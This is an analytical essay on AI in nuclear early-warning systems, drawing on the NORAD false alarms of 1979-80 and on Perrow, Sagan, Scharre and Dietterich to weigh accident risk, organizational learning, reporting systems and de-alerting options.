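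Dietterich would also let the AI halt operations if it detected overconfidence, complacency or hubris in the team. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), he compares this to the right of any human member to stop work. The comparison fails for nuclear warning, because a government that halts its own warning system cannot detect an attack. The software should be able to withdraw its own score but not stop anything else. Software that rated officers for hubris might also discourage them from challenging it.

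### Scharre's doubts

*Machine Failing* notes that scholars have proposed high-reliability practices for managing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, doubted that this would work. Like Perrow, he thought some failures were inevitable. The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure continues before a person can correct it.

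He accepted that SUBSAFE had greatly reduced the risk of losing submarines. But he considered the American submarine force a very specific community, unlike much of the US military and other countries' submarine forces. He thought applying its standards to all autonomous weapons, across many services and countries, would be "effectively impossible". He also took nuclear near-misses as a warning. If militaries couldn't reliably control nuclear weapons, he was less confident that they could control autonomous ones, which might seem safe enough not to need special care.

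Dietterich draws on Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), for the opposite purpose. The book reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shootdown, and Dietterich takes this to suggest that only high-reliability organizations can safely use autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, because safety could require practices that most of the organizations needing them can't achieve.

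Scharre's objection about scale is weaker for a warning desk. A country needs only a few such desks and could select and train their crews as carefully as it does submariners. But a false alarm in any nuclear-armed country could start a war, so one country's good practice isn't enough.

Before the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Scharre points out that even a weapon that is right 99.99 percent of the time could cause hundreds of accidents if it encounters friendly forces millions of times. A warning model with the same accuracy that screened 1,000 tracks a day would make a mistake about every ten days, and the crew would have to catch each one.

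Scharre wants to keep a person in the loop as a buffer to loosen the coupling. His example is C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets and mortars. Its software tracks incoming rounds and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but the system can't fire until an operator confirms the target. A warning desk could divide the work similarly.

He also gives a reason to doubt that this would help when time is short. Teams of people and computers could beat computers alone at chess, but when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds, the human added nothing and might even introduce errors. Officers who had one minute to check an alert might be no more useful. Under Dietterich's rule, a government that set such a deadline shouldn't give the officers a model, however careful they are.

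## What stops nuclear organizations learning from near-misses, and does AI change it?

Careful crews treat a near-miss as a possible sign of trouble elsewhere, but this helps only if someone finds out what went wrong, admits it and tells the people who can act on it. Sagan described four barriers to such learning in nuclear organizations. The cause of a near-miss is often ambiguous, so people can draw whatever lesson they prefer. People who fear blame, or whose unit could lose money or standing, have reason to favor an explanation that spares them. Reports to superiors may be inaccurate. Secrecy keeps the evidence from outsiders who might question the official account.

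NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a good test of Sagan's argument because Congress investigated them and the government has since released many internal memos. The alarms also provide the best evidence against it, since officers rejected every one and the military made real changes afterwards.

### What the screens showed and what the forces did

In November 1979, NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data reached the live warning displays. In 1980, a faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages to other command posts. The chip caused three alarms, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. The National Security Archive has published many of the records and gives the number of missiles shown on the screens in November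 1979.

| Alarm | What the screens showed | What the forces did | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him | NORAD banned connecting the test computer without notice |
| May 28, 1980 | 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command, for six seconds | Nothing | NORAD began a technical investigation |
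| June 3, 1980 | 2 and then 200 submarine missiles at Strategic Air Command; 200 missiles at the Pentagon 12 minutes after the first false display | Bomber crews started engines, and a Pacific command aircraft took off | Engineers added software to catch a repeat |
| June 6, 1980 | 2,000 land-based missiles at Strategic Air Command | Bomber crews started engines | NORAD switched to a backup computer and redesigned its messages |

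During the November 1979 false alarm, officers noticed within about a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes, according to Brown's report (attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), or in eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

The alarm of June 3 lasted about half an hour, although officers doubted it almost at once. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), they doubted it because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

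The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference set off other procedures that sent the Pacific Command's airborne command post into the air after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

### Why the alarms continued after the first repair

Brown told Carter in November that the possibility of a recurrence had been "eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating and warning everyone concerned. He also had officials review the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft, and no fighters took off in June.

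The faulty chip was in a different part of the system, so a rule about test data could not have prevented its failure. A broader review might have limited the consequences. NORAD still had no display of what it was sending to other posts, and Strategic Air Command's duty officer still had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack. The military changed both only after June.

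The investigation into the June 3 alarm helped cause the one on June 6. Engineers had returned the computers to their June 3 configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and trace it. The error recurred, the new software didn't catch it in time, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Like the November alarm, this one happened while NORAD was running tests on a live warning system.

NORAD had seen that danger beforehand. Its officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had asked for a separate test computer but were refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A separate test facility opened on September 29, 1980, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts its cost at $16 million.

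### The four barriers at NORAD

The causes were more ambiguous than most accounts suggest. A review board spent about four months on the November alarm and could not reproduce the exact failure. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. In July 1980 Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Hart and Goldwater's report nevertheless names the chip as the cause without mentioning this result.

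Uncertainty like this makes it easier to blame a person or a part. Early press reports said that a NORAD staff member had loaded the wrong tape, a claim the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Forty years later, UPI (2019) still attributed the alarm to a lieutenant colonel who had used the wrong machine. Sagan objected that officials blamed individuals or a 46-cent chip to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. GAO's explanation was closer to Sagan's. The agency called the failures preventable and traced them to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

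Brown's views show both self-interest and a willingness to learn. In November he found "considerable reassurance" in how the system had worked and, according to a White House summary, considered it vindicated. By June he was telling Carter that the situation was very serious and that he had less confidence in the computers. But he wanted to pursue the repairs with "a minimum of publicity", and he suggested telling the public that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, although nobody could know that they would (Brown 1980, in *False Missile Alerts*).

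The official accounts also contradict one another. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had increased their alert in November, but Perrow wrote that a thousand land-based missiles went on low-level alert. GAO lists June 6 among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says the alarm stayed below that level. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters took off in November because of an earlier alert, which Sagan found was untrue.

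The best-known story about these alarms may be misdated. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to the November alarm. But the June 3 alarm fits the hour better, since it began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and it also fits the repeated 2s in the figure of 2,200.

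Secrecy made such errors hard to correct. The public version of Hart and Goldwater's report doesn't mention the May 28 alarm, which outsiders learned of only in 2012. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) criticized the Pentagon for still censoring much of Brown's June memo. Some secrecy was reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a description of what fools a warning system, but that reason hardly applies to a worn-out chip or a refused budget request.

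### The case that NORAD learned

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people correctly judged the false data at every step. Warrior Maven, drawing on their report, calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. The crews had practice. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or equipment changes and another 147 about possible threats. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none went further.

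The changes after June 1980 were also substantial. NORAD redesigned its routine line checks, which had looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero. Its commander could now see what the other posts received, and computers checked outgoing messages for errors. According to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, Strategic Air Command was no longer to change its posture unless NORAD was confident in the warning or data directly from the sensors supported it. The analyst Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alerts. If he is right, NORAD had learned the most important lesson, which was how to keep warning failures from causing alerts.

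Other evidence is less favorable. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's summary of that testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, notes that false events were continuing and that the command center still lacked an uninterruptible power supply. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, a 1986 GAO report found that the main command centers still processed and displayed warning data in different ways. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reports that after almost eight years, no phase of the five programs to modernize the system was working.

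The military seems to have learned quickly from faults that engineers could locate and slowly from problems that took money or agreement between commands to fix. Hart and Goldwater found that management of the warning system was split among four Air Force commands.

Sagan also argued that the same false alarms might have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. In the first half of 1980, 69 conferences dealt with possible threats. If they came at random times, the chance that a separate one would have begun during the 33 minutes of the June 3 alarm was roughly 1 in 100. That chance is small for one alarm but not negligible over decades of alarms. A second event wouldn't have meant war, but it would have removed the officers' simplest reason to doubt the alarm, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

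Learning to dismiss false alarms is also risky. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the data as false, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began amid such errors. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

### What AI would do to each barrier

A failure in a learned component would be easier to reproduce but harder to explain. If the component's internal settings are fixed and NORAD has kept the input, engineers can rerun the case and get the same wrong answer. They could not reproduce the November failure, and they could not reliably reproduce the chip failure. But a learned component's error may come from thousands of settings acting together, so there may be no single part to replace.

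Engineers would probably retrain the model on the case that fooled it, which would remove the error without showing them why it happened. A model that mistook a burning pipeline for a missile might learn what such fires look like, or only that this region produces false alarms. Engineers could test which it had learned by showing it new fires, but even if 30 of them caused no error, up to a tenth of such fires might still fool the model. They should also test whether it still detects a real missile from the same region.

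Every false alarm also gives engineers another labeled example of something that wasn't an attack, but they have no examples of a real attack. Suppose retraining removes nine out of ten false alarms but lowers the share of real attacks the model would detect from 99 to 90 percent. Crews would notice and welcome the drop in false alarms within weeks, but engineers would have to use simulated attacks to look for the drop in detection, because daily operation wouldn't reveal it.

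AI could make blame easier to shift. An inquiry might stop at "the model was wrong", as an earlier one stopped at the 46-cent chip, before anyone asks who set the deadline or removed the separate sensor displays. Commanders could also blame the officer who accepted the model's score, and the supplier could blame the data the military provided.

Supplier confidentiality would add to military secrecy. The supplier might treat its model's training data and methods as trade secrets, and the military might be unable to show the supplier the classified readings that led to the model's error. Neither would then have everything needed to explain the error. A contract could require the supplier to open its records to cleared investigators, but the government would have to insist on this before buying the model.

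AI could help most by making reporting more accurate. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications until June 1980, though its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. Software could count these events automatically from complete logs, which would also record each sensor reading, the model's version and score, what every screen showed, and when each officer acted. Ordinary software can keep these logs, but they become essential when a system includes a learned component, because nobody can reconstruct that component's behavior from a written rule.

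Logs could have shown whether the November alarm lasted six minutes or eight, but not why someone refused to pay for a test computer. Logging may also make officers hesitate to challenge a score or write down their doubts, if they expect their superiors to search the logs for mistakes.

### Replaying old alarms

An archive of old alarms would let engineers test every new model against known mistakes before installing it. The June data would be easy, because even a simple program could detect that different posts were receiving different numbers. The November data would be much harder. The simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack, so a model that processed only those data should report one. To detect the error, it would also need the satellite and radar readings from the same minutes. A useful archive must therefore preserve data from all the channels, including those that detected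 nothing.

Another useful case is the alarm of October 3, 1979. Odom, a White House military aide, reports in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The duty officer considered alerting the top leadership but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also tracked a falling space object with high confidence. Replaying the alarm with a new model could show whether the model would treat such an object differently, and whether its score would have made the officer less willing to wait.

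Simulations could also combine past events to test Sagan's claim about coincidences without waiting for a real one. Engineers might add the false numbers of June 3 to the real Soviet exercise of March 15, 1980, when one of four submarine-launched missiles briefly appeared to threaten the United States. Serving officers could then respond to the combined scenario with and without the model's advice.

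Replaying old alarms can't test interactions that nobody has recorded or imagined. Hayes asks how far the lessons of Cold War near-misses still apply now that some states are modernizing their command systems while others let theirs decay. Replays are best used as a minimum test and, as June 6 showed, kept off live equipment.

### When risky practices become normal

People can also stop seeing a warning sign as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem acceptable because disaster doesn't follow. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies.

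Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, past success makes people overconfident, information gets lost between departments (which Vaughan called structural secrecy), and outside overseers grow too close to those they oversee. The paper illustrates these with three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, then argues from published sources that all four are at work in AI companies.

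Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its rubber seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The paper's account of Three Mile Island emphasizes operators' habit of handling small anomalies informally. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, had flight-control software that relied on a single sensor, and Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

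Because all three cases ended in disaster, they show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they lead to failure, as Barkett and colleagues accept. Their section on AI companies has the same weakness, because it fits examples to the four mechanisms without comparing companies that drifted with companies that did not.

The paper is about developers, so it applies to the military most directly through its suppliers. A warning center that relied on a company's own tests would repeat the arrangement at Boeing. Some of the mechanisms the paper describes also apply to NORAD. Brown's reaction in November 1979 resembles false assurance from past success, and NORAD couldn't see what its computers were sending to other posts.

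Normalized deviance explains testing on the live system less well, because NORAD's officers had not come to regard it as safe and had asked for a separate computer. Teaching them about normalized deviance would have changed little, since the obstacle was the budget. The paper also recommends that managers answer safety objections in writing and that objections go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to deliver, which fits this case better. If this rule had existed in 1979, someone would have had to sign a written refusal of the officers' request.

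### What a confidential reporting system would need

Barkett and colleagues also recommend reporting systems for AI modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The system is confidential rather than anonymous, as the paper describes it, because NASA's analysts know who sent a report and can call with questions before they remove the name. The FAA generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations they report promptly, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

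NASA's role matters because it does not license or discipline pilots. A nuclear reporting system would need a similar body outside the warning commands, with security clearances and engineers who could examine the models. Removing names from reports would not protect officers as it protects pilots, because thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a handful of officers are on duty when a particular alarm occurs. Officers would need a legal guarantee against punishment for honest errors, with exceptions for sabotage and deliberate falsification.

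Suppliers should have to report faults too, including those they find through other customers. The system should also collect cases in which an officer correctly overruled the model. Aviation's reporting system can't measure how often errors happen, because its reports are voluntary. A warning center could compare its voluntary reports with its automatic logs to find out which kinds of error its officers weren't reporting.

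The full reports would have to stay secret, but a government could publish lessons about procedures, staffing and money, along with yearly counts like those Hart and Goldwater published for the conferences. It could also discuss those lessons with its adversaries. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the November alarm, Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", although the Soviet Union had its own warning system and an obvious interest in what had gone wrong.

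## Does AI strengthen Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear weapons?

Honest reporting would make nuclear command safer, but in the last chapter of *Normal Accidents* Perrow put nuclear weapons among the technologies he thought too dangerous to keep, however well people ran them. His case depends partly on the chance of an accident, which AI could raise or lower, and partly on what would be lost by giving up the weapons, which AI affects much less.

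### The argument of Perrow's last chapter

Piccard's *Book Review* describes a chart on which Perrow sorted technologies by the cost of their alternatives and by their net catastrophic potential, counting both system accidents and component failures. Perrow would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining, because their risks are fairly low or their alternatives are expensive. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research. He placed nuclear power and nuclear weapons where catastrophic potential is high and alternatives are cheap, and he wanted to abandon both.

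For nuclear weapons, the argument has five premises:

1. Systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling will eventually have accidents, however well people run them.
2. Nuclear weapons and their command systems combine the two.
3. One accident could kill a vast number of people.
4. Doing without nuclear weapons would cost relatively little.
5. Society should abandon a technology when its catastrophic potential is very high and the alternatives are cheap.

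Few people dispute that an accident could be catastrophic. Perrow cared most about bystanders and future generations, who face the danger without pay or consent, and he left operators out of his count. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* praises his concern for future generations but calls his treatment of economic consequences "vague and superficial". Perrow admitted his weighing was "impressionistic".

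The weakest premise is that giving up nuclear weapons would have few drawbacks. Perrow wrote that no technological imperative requires the weapons, which is true but doesn't establish this premise. In the 1999 edition, he called unilateral nuclear disarmament "a risky venture" that could reduce accidents and help the economy, but he did not estimate the risk.

Perrow also described milder remedies. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that society should abandon such systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with more linear interactions and looser coupling. After the Fukushima reactor disaster, he again took the harder position, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist" (Perrow 2011).

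Because the chart includes component failures, Perrow's conclusion could still hold even if his theory of system accidents were wrong. In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) recounts how a technician dropped a tool in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. The tool pierced the missile's skin, fuel leaked and the missile exploded, though its warhead did not. Warning software, with or without AI, would have made no difference to that accident.

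### How small yearly risks add up

If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years | Average wait for a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 1,000 years |
| 0.2% | 10% | 18% | 500 years |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p*. Borrie notes that published estimates vary widely and depend on subjective assumptions. He still thinks a rough figure can be useful, since most people would not need a more precise number to refuse to board an aircraft with a 1 in 1,000, or even a 1 in 10,000, chance of crashing.

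Perrow calls an accident "inevitable" without saying when it will happen, and even eventual certainty depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. If the yearly risk of an accidental war started at 0.1 percent and halved every ten years, the total chance of one ever happening would be about 1.5 percent. Perrow observed that most industries that began as complex and tightly coupled found ways to become less so. A government could therefore keep its nuclear forces indefinitely at a fairly small total risk, but only if it kept loosening the coupling in them.

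### What deterrence may be worth

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known reply to this kind of pessimism in a debate with Sagan that first appeared as a book in 1995. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons keep the peace because any leader can see that attacking a nuclear-armed country could bring ruin. He thought a small force was enough if it could survive an attack, and that fear of the consequences would also make governments look after their weapons. Sagan answered that military organizations handle the weapons and have their own routines and interests, so a leader's fear doesn't guarantee that those organizations will be careful.

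The two arguments are partly about different dangers. Waltz's is strongest on deliberate attack and Sagan's on accidents, and both can be right. The US government agrees with Waltz about the benefits of nuclear weapons. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Toton and Scouras quote, credits them with a critical role in preventing large conventional wars between nuclear-armed states. Blair (2014) summarizes the official history of the Cold War, in which survivable forces under firm political control prevented nuclear war, but his title, *Mad Fiction*, suggests that he did not believe it.

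The disagreement depends on whether deterrence prevents more deaths than nuclear accidents would cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an accidental nuclear war would kill 100 million people and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. Its expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a conventional war between great powers would kill 50 million, roughly the low end of estimates for the Second World War. Deterrence would then have to lower the yearly chance of such a war by 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives as accidents would take. If AI doubled the accident risk, deterrence would have to lower it by 0.4 points.

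Nobody knows whether the real figure is nearer 0.02 or 2 points, so doubling the accident risk would change the verdict only for someone who already thought the two sides were close. Perrow would also object to the method. He criticized risk assessors for counting deaths and ignoring who bears the danger, and an average can't capture the difference between many small losses and the end of a society. This objection is strong here because a nuclear war might destroy the institutions that would let survivors recover. But we would still need to ask what might happen without the weapons.

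Disarmament has dangers of its own. Governments would still know how to build the weapons, and in a serious crisis several might race to rebuild them. A country that had secretly kept ten warheads would have an enormous advantage over countries with none, though those ten would hardly matter to a country with a thousand. Toton and Scouras point out that changes to arsenals can raise as well as lower the risk that deterrence fails. A country that disarmed alone would end the risk of accidents with its own weapons but would still be exposed to accidents with other countries' weapons.

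AI might make these problems easier to solve. Shanahan lists better tools for monitoring and verifying disarmament among its possible benefits. If software could reliably reveal hidden warheads or the factories that make them, disarmament would be less dangerous, and Perrow's weakest premise would become more plausible. It would have to find things that governments were hiding, so success on known sites would not be enough to show that it worked.

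### What Sagan recommended

Sagan's record of near-accidents supports Perrow's view of the risk, but his best-known conclusion is more limited than Perrow's. In a passage that Borrie quotes, he argued that people who expect nuclear weapons to be safe indefinitely should have to prove it, rather than rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". He also called the idea that deterrence can prevent nuclear war in all circumstances "a belief, not a fact".

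Sagan asked for evidence, and one can agree that it is needed without supporting disarmament. He also wrote for people who would keep running nuclear arsenals. A reviewer quoted by Princeton University Press found "how-to-do-it suggestions for any nation's nuclear planners" in *The Limits of Safety*, and such advice would be pointless if Sagan had wanted his readers simply to give up the weapons.

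Sagan's rule is easiest to apply to proposed changes. A command that wanted to add a machine-learning component would have to show that it made the whole warning process safer, and the absence of past disasters would not count as proof. The same rule should apply to people who propose disarmament, since no one has a safety record for a world where nuclear states have disarmed. The rule therefore favors steps that a government can test and reverse.

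### Three ways AI could change the argument

Perrow noticed that catastrophes are rare partly because so many conditions have to coincide. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but in each case some other condition for a disaster was missing. Similarly, the yearly risk of war from false alarms is roughly the number of serious false alarms a year multiplied by the chance that one leads to war, and AI could change both.

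**AI could raise the risk of war and strengthen Perrow's case** if it made false alarms more convincing or left people less time to reject them. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war. The yearly risk is then 0.1 percent. If AI reduced the alarms to one every ten years, but crews trusted the remaining ones so much that the chance rose to 1 in 50, the yearly risk would double to 0.2 percent. The risk over 50 years would rise from about 5 to about 10 percent.

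To support this claim, researchers would need to compare the same warning crews with and without the software, measuring how often both sensor channels are wrong at the same time and how often officers reject a false alarm in the time they have. Records of near-misses after the software was installed would not be enough, because the old system had near-misses too.

**Governments could give up the AI instead of the weapons.** Perrow's chart supports this. A learned component in a live warning system has high catastrophic potential, and the alternative is usually the country's existing system with better conventional software. That alternative is far easier to adopt than disarmament, so by his reasoning a government should remove the component long before it gives up the weapons. Anyone who uses the dangers of AI to argue for abolition has to explain why removing the AI would not be enough.

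The best reason to think AI strengthens Perrow's case is that governments may be unable or unwilling to remove it from nuclear command systems. Existing commitments to human control mostly don't cover AI in warning and intelligence, and no country can inspect another's software. Shanahan adds that the mere belief that a rival has put AI into its nuclear command could be destabilizing. Failed attempts to keep AI out would support this argument, as would traces of its output in nuclear assessments that were supposed to exclude it.

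A government also has no control over AI that its adversary owns. Shanahan describes a scenario in which AI reliably locates submerged missile submarines and mobile launchers. A country that feared losing them might feel it had to strike first or launch on warning, and removing AI from its own command centers would not help. This is the most serious way AI could strengthen Perrow's case, because it would threaten the forces that now allow a president to wait. To threaten the whole submarine force, however, AI would have to keep finding submarines that are trying to hide, over large areas of ocean and for long periods.

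**AI could cut false alarms and weaken Perrow's case.** In the example above, if false alarms fell by 90 percent and people treated the remaining ones as carefully as before, the yearly risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, and the risk over 50 years to about half a percent. That would be a major gain, but showing it would require evidence about the alarms that get past the first checks. Filtering out alarms that officers would have dismissed anyway, such as those caused by flocks of birds, would do little to reduce the risk. The software would also have to keep detecting real attacks.

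Shanahan judges that the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh AI's benefits for stability. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the arithmetic. Fewer alarms help only if people still have the time and information to question those that remain. Even the best result would not reduce the risk of accidents like the one at Damascus.

### Loosening the system without abolishing it

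Borrie thinks nuclear control systems must be complex and tightly coupled for deterrence to work. If he is right, a government can't make its forces much safer without losing the deterrence Waltz valued. Missile submarines are good evidence that Borrie overstates the point, since they can retaliate days after an attack. Waltz's view that a modest survivable force is enough to deter also implies that there is no need to launch within minutes.

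The main intermediate options change different parts of the system:

| Option | What it changes | Main military objection |
|---|---|---|
| End launch on warning | Loosens coupling, because the president can wait until after an explosion | An enemy might think it could destroy the silos before the missiles left |
| Take silo missiles off alert | Loosens coupling, because crews need much longer to launch | In a crisis, both sides might race to make their missiles ready again |
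| Retire silo missiles | Loosens coupling, because the weapons that create the deadline are gone | An attacker would have far fewer targets to hit, and the country would depend more on submarines |
| Limit AI to offline analysis | Reduces interaction, because no model's output reaches live warning screens | Crews would lose a tool that might clear away false tracks or find a real attack sooner |

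If the United States only dropped launch on warning from its war plans, a president could restore it in a moment as long as the missiles remained ready. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) therefore wants the United States both to drop the option and to take its silo missiles off alert. It cites the bombers' airborne alert, a dangerous form of readiness that the military gave up in 1968 after accidents. The objection that taking missiles off alert would weaken deterrence is serious for the silo missiles alone but much weaker for a force that includes submarines.

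Blair's proposals for taking missiles off alert, as Menrva Books summarizes them, range from removing the missiles' targets to "zero alert", in which crews store warheads or other vital parts separately. Removing targets adds little slack because operators can restore them quickly. Storing warheads separately adds a great deal, but a few depots would be tempting targets, and each side would need to be confident that the other had not secretly put its warheads back. The fear of a race to put warheads back is most justified where a country could win by finishing first, and less convincing if both countries keep submarines that can survive an attack.

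Taking weapons off quick-launch alert has some precedent. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing Nuclear Dangers*, President George H. W. Bush did this with part of the US force in the early 1990s, but President Obama did not carry out his promise to pursue it with Russia. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* combines this step with a cut to about 1,000 deployed warheads. The cut would reduce the damage a war could do, but a president would have no more time to decide with 1,000 missiles on alert than with 1,500. The Simons Foundation's *An Alternative U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* goes further and proposes phasing out the silo missiles over ten years.

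AI would still have many uses if it were limited to offline analysis. Shanahan expects it to be very useful, with little risk, in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery, and engineers could also use it to study old alarms or predict equipment failures. The limit would also have to cover conclusions that analysts copy into live assessments. Commanders would reasonably object to giving up a classifier that might work better than the present software. An exception for a narrow filter would be defensible if officers could always see what it had discarded, but each exception would bring back some of the interactions the limit was meant to prevent.

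The order of these steps matters because ending launch on warning removes the strongest military reason for putting AI into live warning systems. If a government restricts AI but keeps launch on warning, commanders will keep asking for faster software.
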